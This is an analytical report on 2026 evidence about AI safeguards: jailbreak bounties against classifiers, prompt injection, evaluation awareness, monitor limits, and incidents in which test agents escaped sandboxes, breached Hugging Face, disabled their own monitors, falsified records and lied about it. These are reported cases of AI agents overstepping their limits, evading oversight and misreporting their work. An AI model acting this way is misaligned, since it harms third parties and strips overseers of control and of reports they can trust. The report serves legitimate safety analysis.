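Controlled experiments give the cleanest evidence on whether these tools work, because testers define harm beforehand and then measure how much of it gets through. But testers often switch off some safeguards to measure others, so those results apply to a model with only part of its protection.

### Attacks on classifiers

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples that a model writes from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The company built them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every dangerous question in a field. An amateur trying to make a nerve agent would need correct answers to a long series of questions, so a single leaked answer is of limited use.

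Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Some extracted harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report looked like a complete success, but the team traced it to a mistake in how they had connected the classifier to the model. The team doesn't count this against the classifier, although a real attacker could exploit such a mistake.

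The prototype also refused far too many legitimate requests to be usable. The team therefore trained a more lenient version, which blocked over 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. This version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. The reassuring result against human attackers came from the prototype, not from this more practical version.

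The original design did worse in later testing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers sent 695,000 queries to a system built on it and found 13 serious weaknesses. Four of these were universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each to find. Anthropic then built a replacement that judges each answer together with the question that prompted it, and testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries. That is about half the old rate, but the difference could be luck, since the old rate would have produced only about four. A third version had five weaknesses in 569,000 queries, also about half the old rate, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

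The final system withstood over 1,700 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. It flags 0.05% of production traffic and needs about a fortieth of the replacement's computing power. Security defences rarely get stronger while using less computing power, and this result is probably the best experimental evidence for Huang's view that safety is an engineering problem. However, Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The prize money had not attracted the most capable attackers, or had not motivated them enough.

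Anthropic's researchers led both of these studies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, provides an outside view. The time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes in one generation of models to several hours in the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But they found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies.

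Several hours of expert work will deter most amateurs and give a developer time to notice the attempts and close the account, but it won't deter a well-funded group. Hours of human effort may also already be a poor measure of how long a safeguard will hold, because in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Agents also face prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks for testing AI systems, tried 1,810 of them on Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI reports that with 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacks still succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

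### Filtering and training

Researchers test data filtering by measuring how much work it takes to put the missing knowledge back. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models whose developers removed text related to biological threats from the training data. The researchers then trained these models on such text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly the text of 2,500 novels. The filtered models resisted this training better than models with other safeguards in all comparisons but one. Further training on harmless encyclopaedia text left the filtered models unchanged but weakened two of the other safeguards.

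Filtering did less well when AISI tested it in October 2026 on open-weight models that work with proteins instead of language. AISI found it effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", which is the same kind of further training. Filtering therefore makes the knowledge harder to recover, but how much harder seems to depend a good deal on the kind of model. Developers can't assume that the result for language models applies to specialised biological models, where it might matter most.

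Other experiments try to change how a model behaves. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of whether training can reduce scheming, which is when a model secretly pursues aims its users would not approve of. They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason through written principles against covert action before acting. In tests that differed from the training tasks, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%.

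Training alone reduced covert action thirtyfold, but some of that improvement may have occurred because the models thought they were being tested. The trained models remarked more often in their reasoning that someone might be testing them, and the researchers showed that this belief itself reduced covert action. When they made a model less aware of the test, it misbehaved more.

Anthropic has gone further and automated the search for better training. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude work on ten known faults in other models, including deception, susceptibility to jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude proposed training methods and data, tested them against several safety benchmarks and used the results to try again. It found a fix for all ten faults, and on deception it closed 85%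 of what Anthropic calls the safety gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. The best methods also worked on benchmarks not used in the search and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

If other teams can reproduce this, developers may be able to correct a fault quickly and cheaply once they have a reliable score for it. The main limitation is the need for a score. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks already measure, so the result tells us little about faults nobody has thought to measure. The result would also mean less for a model that recognised the benchmarks and behaved well only on them.

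### Agents that exceed their instructions

Many of the less favourable results come from tests of agents, which have more ways to go wrong than a chatbot answering questions. AISI, which defines cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve a task's goal, said in July 2026 that every model it had tested tried to cheat at least some of the time in its cybersecurity evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

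A week later, AISI discovered that agents in one of its own evaluations had been acting against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, using seven models. AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see what the models could do at their best. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for accepting it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

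With the classifiers off, these runs mostly tested whether a model's training would keep it within its task. Mythos 5's training failed to do this in about one run in five. The set-up was partly to blame. The prompt named several systems as out of scope, but AISI had not told the agents what internet use was allowed, as OpenAI points out in its account. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means. But AISI found the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution.

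AISI had also unintentionally tested its own supervision. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox, but the agents did not need to because they already had open internet access. AISI has since added tighter network controls and live monitoring, and had resumed most of its evaluations by the beginning of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

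OpenAI's tests before Astra's September release suggested that the new model would behave much better. In one, researchers took the hardest problems from a cybersecurity benchmark and planted an easier target outside the assigned task, a temptation similar to the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. Astra never attacked it. AISI then built its own test, based on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects. It gave agents difficult security challenges in a simulation of the entire internet, so that nothing they did could reach a real system, and counted how often they carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. The table compares AISI's rates, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), with those in OpenAI's system card.

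| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying or evading a blocked command | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a planted target outside the task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsifying data in simulated research | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completing a simulated supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

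Astra looks much safer than its predecessor in every row but the last, where it looks nearly five times worse. Anyone who saw only the first four rows would probably conclude that the problem was almost solved. OpenAI and AISI both tested the model without its usual safeguards, so missing classifiers can't explain why they got opposite results. More likely, OpenAI's training taught the model to resist some temptations but not others. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero in its test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary.

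The 29.2% also needs care because the system card, published on 3 September, gives an earlier AISI result of 60 attacks in 499 runs, or 12%. AISI was still running follow-up experiments then, and the test may have changed before it published the higher figure on 28 September. Both figures come from runs where the instructions did not say whether the internet was in or out of bounds. When AISI ruled out the internet more explicitly in the earlier version of the test, the attacks fell to 2 in 500. Clear instructions are therefore an easy and effective safeguard, provided whoever writes them has foreseen the problem.

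In a subset of runs that AISI examined, Astra's reasoning always addressed what was in scope, yet it often exceeded that scope anyway. It also frequently asked for permission first, which neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-5.5 did, but this is an improvement only if a person answers. Help Net Security reports that an automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and that it sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

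OpenAI's replay of its staff's coding tasks probably gives a better idea of everyday work than any of these deliberately difficult tests. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, the kind a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's responses (0.06%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.13%). In one flagged case, Astra took a password-like token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, when the user had only asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. These rates are low, but a popular coding agent handles a very large number of tasks.

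Meanwhile, a rare failure could now do more damage. In AISI's hardest simulated network, Astra took control in all 11 runs it completed, and its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, and that the test ran without internet access. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The test therefore measures the capabilities that the safeguards must contain, and provides no evidence that the safeguards would fail.

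### When a model recognises a test

All of these tests are less informative if the model detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and usually measure it by counting how often a model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. At Astra's maximum effort the rate was 50.6%. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. This applies to the 0.17% in the table, which would otherwise be one of Astra's best results.

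More realistic tests reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI found signs that the model suspected a test in 9.6% of Astra's responses and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, so voiced suspicion can't explain the improvement. Suspicion that the models didn't voice might explain it, but counting their remarks can't detect that.

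Keeping a test secret from a capable agent is also hard. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform, with some countermeasures to stop the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one human operator, and reconstructed part of AISI's research history.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, which makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. It may also act recklessly because it believes nothing is real, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. AISI concedes that its supply-chain test may have exaggerated the danger in this way, because Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. The 29.2% figure is much less worrying if Astra attacks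 only when it has correctly concluded that the targets are fake.

That possibility offers limited comfort, because a model that would attack only fake targets is safe only if it can reliably tell which ones are fake. Models can get this wrong. According to the system card, models from other developers had described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their task in earlier security incidents.

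### Reasoning that reveals less

Developers could worry less about this if they could read a model's reasons for its actions. OpenAI tests whether they can by having a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what the first one did, and comparing the answers with the truth. OpenAI gives the monitor only the first model's chain of thought, only its actions, or everything.

Astra's chain of thought was less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra writes shorter reasoning that often omits the evidence a monitor needs. Monitors that saw everything also generally did worse on Astra than on Sol. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra, but that wasn't always a good sign. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and OpenAI found that the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra "was worse at hiding the violation".

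Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models questions along with an instruction about their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. With a chain of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. A model that can control its reasoning in this way may also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of it.

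OpenAI tested for that more directly by instructing Astra to complete a coding task while secretly sabotaging one of the company's systems. The test ran in an isolated copy of the system. A monitor that saw the whole record and was set to catch as much as possible caught almost all of the sabotage. The production monitoring system must also decide which alerts are urgent enough to page the security team, and Astra sometimes kept its sabotage below that level. When instructed, Astra could also underperform on evaluations without being caught by monitors designed to detect that. This matters for every capability test because developers use low scores to decide that a model needs fewer safeguards.

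OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. This is a reasonable defence of the sabotage results, but not of the drop in the first set of tests, where nobody had asked Astra to hide anything.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so misbehaviour that takes a lot of thinking should still leave a trace. But Astra can now do a wider range of tasks with no written reasoning, and AISI's tests suggest that the length of such tasks may have increased about tenfold. If monitoring declines by similar amounts with later models, OpenAI expects that it would soon have "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misaligned behaviour with its current monitors. The company promises not to let monitoring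 decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned.

### A monitor that is 99% accurate

Even a very good monitor has trouble finding rare events. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. These figures are invented and fairly generous.

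The monitor catches 99 of the harmful actions and misses one. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, because 0.1% of nearly 10 million is 10,000. Staff receive about 10,100 alerts a day, and roughly one in a hundred is real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 210 people working eight-hour days. They will spend most of their time checking false alarms and will probably get worse at noticing real alerts.

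The company could raise the threshold for an alert. If that cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, there would be about 1,000 false alarms a day, but the monitor would also miss more harmful actions. Or the company could have another model sort the alerts and page someone only for the most serious, as OpenAI does. That makes the workload manageable but adds a stage where a real case can be missed, and Astra had some success at this stage in the sabotage test. As models behave better, harmful actions become rarer, so a larger share of the alerts are false. If harmful actions were a hundred times more common, about half of the alerts would be real.

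The 99% figure is also uncertain. Researchers have to estimate it by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor catches. If they plant 100 and the monitor misses one, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 5%, because the sample is small. A larger test would narrow that range.

More testing will not help if the model behaves differently outside the test. Suppose that 80 of the day's 100 harmful actions resemble the planted ones, and the monitor catches 99% of them. The model takes the other 20 only when it detects no oversight, and it writes down little about them, so the monitor catches only half. It now misses about 11 harmful actions a day instead of one. The number of alerts falls only from about 10,100 to about 10,090, which nobody would notice, so the company would go on quoting 99%.

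The estimate of 100 harmful actions could be wrong for the same reason if it came from tests in which the model was careful. Developers can partly check both numbers by investigating a random sample of actions that raised no alert. But with only 11 missed actions among 10 million, a sample of 10,000 would usually contain none of them.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is the broadest review so far of this kind of evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It came out in February, before the July incidents and Astra.

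The report concludes that technical safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations. Getting harmful answers from a model has become harder, but attackers still sometimes succeed. The experts therefore recommend defence in depth, which means using several layers of safeguards. They are more pessimistic about open-weight models.

They also conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. In results since February, Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's defences against prompt injection support the conclusion that safeguards are improving, while Astra's evaluation awareness and less revealing reasoning support the warning about tests.

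Extra safeguards help less if they share a weakness. A model that recognises tests and writes down little of its reasoning would weaken both alignment tests and chain-of-thought monitoring. Network controls and human review of code don't share that weakness. In AISI's July runs, the network controls were missing, and a human reviewer stopped the malicious code.

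## What happened when safeguards failed in 2026

In AISI's July tests, agents reached the live internet because the testers had left access open. OpenAI had blocked access in its own tests that month, but its agents got out anyway and broke into another company. This attack is the year's best documented incident, since the victim, OpenAI and an outside team have each published an account.

### The attack on Hugging Face

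The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. As in AISI's tests, the cyber classifiers were off. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents fetched software packages from a shared internal store.

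From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents. Many had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw couldn't lead to the flag. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other, 93% were among those 198.

Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how stuck agents began looking for ways to cheat and noticed traces of each other in the package store. One worked out how to leave messages there, and about 1,200 agents joined this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents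 in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had a universal cheat, because they had worked out how the test generated its flags. But they believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. According to METR, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the nonexistent check, and broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about how it worked.

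On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. By the following afternoon about 700 agents were taking part in an attack on the company's servers. More than 90% of the agents already established on the message board joined in. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group's research and were inclined to help their peers.

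OpenAI gives a slightly different explanation, saying the agents were searching online for solutions to the test. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not have been enough, because many agents already had their answers and were trying to find out how OpenAI would grade them.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production data-processing workers, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for several internal systems. According to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected with cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models.

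The damage was small for an attack that gained so much access, mainly because the agents were only looking for information about a test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Agents with a different goal could have used the same access to do far more damage.

### Who noticed and what stopped it

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its system for sorting security signals, which uses a language model, detected it, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and told the police. They used an open-weight AI model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events after commercial models refused. When the company published its disclosure on 16 July, it still didn't know whose agents had attacked it.

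OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its package store. Investigators following it up found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes. OpenAI took nine days to find the link, and found it only because agents had also attacked its own systems.

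By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including all 11 main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI may have ended part of the attack, but only by accident, because it didn't yet know about it.

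The response on 19 July was faster, though still slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. One agent solved its assigned problem three minutes before the shutdown began. OpenAI had reportedly shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, but later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

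### Earlier warnings

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. On 8 May an agent in a training run tried to reach the internet through the package store and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file, and others soon began replying to such notes. By 26 May agents had found a way onto the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

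On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the package store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board. They advised that nobody needed to stop the run, and it continued until the agents overloaded the store late on 4 July.

On 5 July investigators discovered that agents had taken over the store and took it offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

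Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders in charge of incident response did not know in early July about the message board or its significance. Staff had seen the board on 27 June, so this was partly a failure to pass on information.

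OpenAI also says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the tools OpenAI had at the time had already raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July. Staff let the run continue after the first alert, and after the second they restarted testing within two days. An earlier alert would have prevented the attack only if someone had acted on it, so OpenAI's new rule that responders pause a run when in doubt probably matters more than the better monitor.

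### Incidents that surfaced later

OpenAI found more cases when it searched its old records. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, drawing on reporting by Fortune, describes four from June that OpenAI published in October. In one, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found someone's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something it needed for its task. The model considered whether it had permission, then reasoned that the money looked abandoned and that somebody would probably steal it anyway.

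OpenAI classed two of the other cases as critical. In one, a model that was supposed only to look up public information got into an organisation's internal system, changed it and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. It did not tell its evaluators. In the other, a model took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website after the site first refused its request. In the fourth case, an agent that knew it had no permission to use the internet found a way to use it, and kept working on the method after finishing its task. OpenAI did not discover three of the four cases until August or September.

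Anthropic has had similar failures. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had found a fourth case by September, according to Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026).

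A much smaller incident involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less powerful models. On 18 July, Anthropic had it invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, and it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. The model had open access to the web and a form it could fill in, so it didn't have to get past any barrier.

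Cross (2026) says in a trade news article, *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, that Meta's agents also escaped a test environment that summer and reached an outside organisation's systems. This secondary account deserves less weight than the developers' own reports.

Outsiders have found at least one possible case themselves. On 28 September Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents had tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. The attempts were crude and apparently failed. Transluce said the attempts resembled activity it had recently attributed to OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently link them to the company. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

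OpenAI agents disabled safety monitoring in two incidents in October. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts to OpenAI's security team while repairing a testing system. It took an earlier instruction not to send messages on the workplace chat app as permission. On 6 October a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not.

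OpenAI doesn't know whether the agents were being too literal or tend to evade monitoring. It is developing tests to find out, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Both agents considered whether they should keep the safeguards, so neither seems to have disabled them without noticing. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Misreading the instruction may have been an innocent mistake, but the false answer to the programmer is harder to explain as one.

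### How long discovery and disclosure took

The table covers the cases with reasonably clear event and disclosure dates. Delays count from the event's first date, and a dash marks a detail missing from the published accounts cited above.

| Case | Event | Developer found out | Public disclosure | Who found it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts on a Canadian archive (OpenAI link unconfirmed) | 28 May, 9 June | – | 28 September (123 days) | Transluce | The attempts apparently failed |
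| Takeover of OpenAI's package store | 26 June | 5 July (9 days) | By 26 August (up to 61 days) | OpenAI, after an outage | OpenAI took the store offline |
| Purchase from a stranger's wallet (OpenAI) | 26 June | September (at least 67 days) | October (over 100 days) | OpenAI | – |
| Three breaches during tests (Anthropic) | From April | – | 30 July (about three months or more for the earliest) | – | – |
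| Attack on Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July (9 days) | 16 July by Hugging Face (5 days); 21 July by OpenAI (10 days) | Hugging Face | Many runs stopped for unknown reasons; Hugging Face locked out the rest |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | – | 9 October (83 days) | – | The tip went to spam |
| Takeover of some OpenAI servers | 19 July | 19 July (same day) | By 26 August (up to 38 days) | OpenAI's security monitoring | OpenAI stopped the test runs |
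| Security alerts switched off (OpenAI) | 3 October | – | 20 October (17 days) | OpenAI | – |
| Monitor removed (OpenAI) | 6 October | 6 October (same day) | 20 October (14 days) | OpenAI | – |

OpenAI noticed incidents most quickly when agents interfered with its own systems or with work its staff were watching. When agents harmed someone else, OpenAI did not necessarily see anything wrong, and it could take months to find the incident. Where we know how an incident outside the developer ended, usually either the target's defences stopped the agents or the agents failed on their own. Being able to switch off a model is of little use to a developer until it knows there is a problem.

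The public learned soonest about the attack that the victim disclosed. It also learned fairly quickly about the UK institute's own July incident, which CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported 11 days after it began. When only the developer knew about a case, the public often waited around three months to learn of it.

The October cases took only two or three weeks. OpenAI may have improved, but an October incident that takes three months to discover could not have been published by late October. The recent cases therefore include only those that OpenAI found quickly, and the apparent improvement could shrink or disappear as slower discoveries are published.

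### Why the safeguards failed

Some of the causes were ordinary setup mistakes. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials for the package store and relied on software that contained unknown flaws. Anthropic misconfigured its evaluations. Each company could have prevented some of the harm by giving its agents less access.

Gaps in monitoring let the mistakes go unnoticed. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring did not yet cover these test runs, so nobody was systematically reading the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In the hospital-data case, another model marked the agent's answers correct or incorrect but did not consistently flag how the agent had obtained the data.

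The models' own behaviour is harder to correct because OpenAI's training encouraged it. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, received a reward, and so became more likely to do something similar. OpenAI's review found that attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure became more common over part of the research model's training. Agents had also learned to work together through an official tool, and OpenAI believes this habit carried over to improvised channels.

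Yoshua Bengio had suggested much the same explanation in September, according to Financiarul. When the scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the model for it. A company can close a network connection in an afternoon, but it can't be sure that a model has lost a habit it learned over a long training run.

Anthropic found something similar when it reviewed Mythos 5's behaviour in the UK institute's tests. According to Associated Press, the company found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real developers. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to act destructively.

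### Engineering errors that developers can fix

People who share Huang's view can point out that none of these failures required a new theory of AI safety. Only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lessons predate the incidents: isolating whatever runs code, limiting what each account can do, and watching how automated accounts behave.

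The tests also ran without several safeguards that protect ordinary users. When OpenAI later tested its models with the system prompt and software it uses in products, their tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attack run it examined. OpenAI ran both sets of tests itself after the attack, but the results make it hard to treat the attack as evidence that the full set of safeguards fails.

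OpenAI eventually fixed a good deal. It removed the package store from the affected research environment and put risky code behind two layers of network isolation. It also gave METR and Redwood more than a thousand transcripts with the models' reasoning unredacted, and METR called the exercise an excellent precedent.

### Failures that developers did not catch in time

Planned Obsolescence, a blog on which one of METR's investigators wrote in a personal capacity, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Whether or not that prediction is right, finding and fixing a fault, as the engineering view recommends, was not enough. OpenAI did so on 5 July, and agents found another way out within days.

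The causes of these failures may be ordinary, but the usual repairs were too slow. Engineers can usually repair a fault before anyone exploits the next one, but that is much less certain when tens of thousands of agents are looking for it and sharing what they find. On 19 July, agents in another run regained administrator access using material left over from the earlier attack.

Whether the failure was an engineering error or something deeper matters less to Huang's conclusion than who caught it. His second condition is that the tools work. In July, OpenAI's containment failed, and its monitoring detected the problem several times without leading anyone to prevent the attack. The condition was not met then, though better engineering could meet it later. A firm that relied on its own confidence, as Huang advises, would have resumed testing on 7 July, because OpenAI evidently thought it had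 dealt with the problem.

The incidents also bear on his fourth condition, that outsiders can check. METR and Redwood learned a great deal, but on OpenAI's terms. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions with them, and could redact non-public information, although METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, its planned fixes would work, or the attack belonged to a wider pattern. METR also admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about the report's wording.

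Even the records were not entirely reliable. METR found that agents had faked the output of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only in small and obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read a different record from the one METR received. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. They had little choice, given the amount of text and the time available. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

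### Successes and failures that nobody reports

Case reports don't show how often safeguards work, because developers generally don't publish a detailed report when a sandbox holds or a classifier blocks an attack. On 9 July, for example, OpenAI's network controls stopped an agent from reaching the internet, and we know this only because the agent then found another route. Ten incidents would be alarming in a thousand risky runs but impressive in a billion. To judge the safeguards, we would also need to know the number of runs and how many attempts the safeguards stopped.

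It is equally hard to know how many failures are missing from the public record. OpenAI's public page listed 19 incidents in October. California alleges in a lawsuit that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). The state has yet to prove this, and it may count incidents differently. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many may be trivial, but the number gives some idea of how much a public list could omit.

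Comparisons between companies are unreliable for the same reason. OpenAI has the longest list of incidents here partly because it searched millions of old records and published some of what it found. A developer that never searches will have a shorter list even if its models behave no better.

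## Why a company might not use a tool it has

Searching old records costs a developer money and harms its reputation. This matters for Huang's third condition, that developers use their tools even when doing so is expensive. Economists asked when a business will pay to protect other people long before anyone applied the question to AI.

### Lawsuits or safety rules

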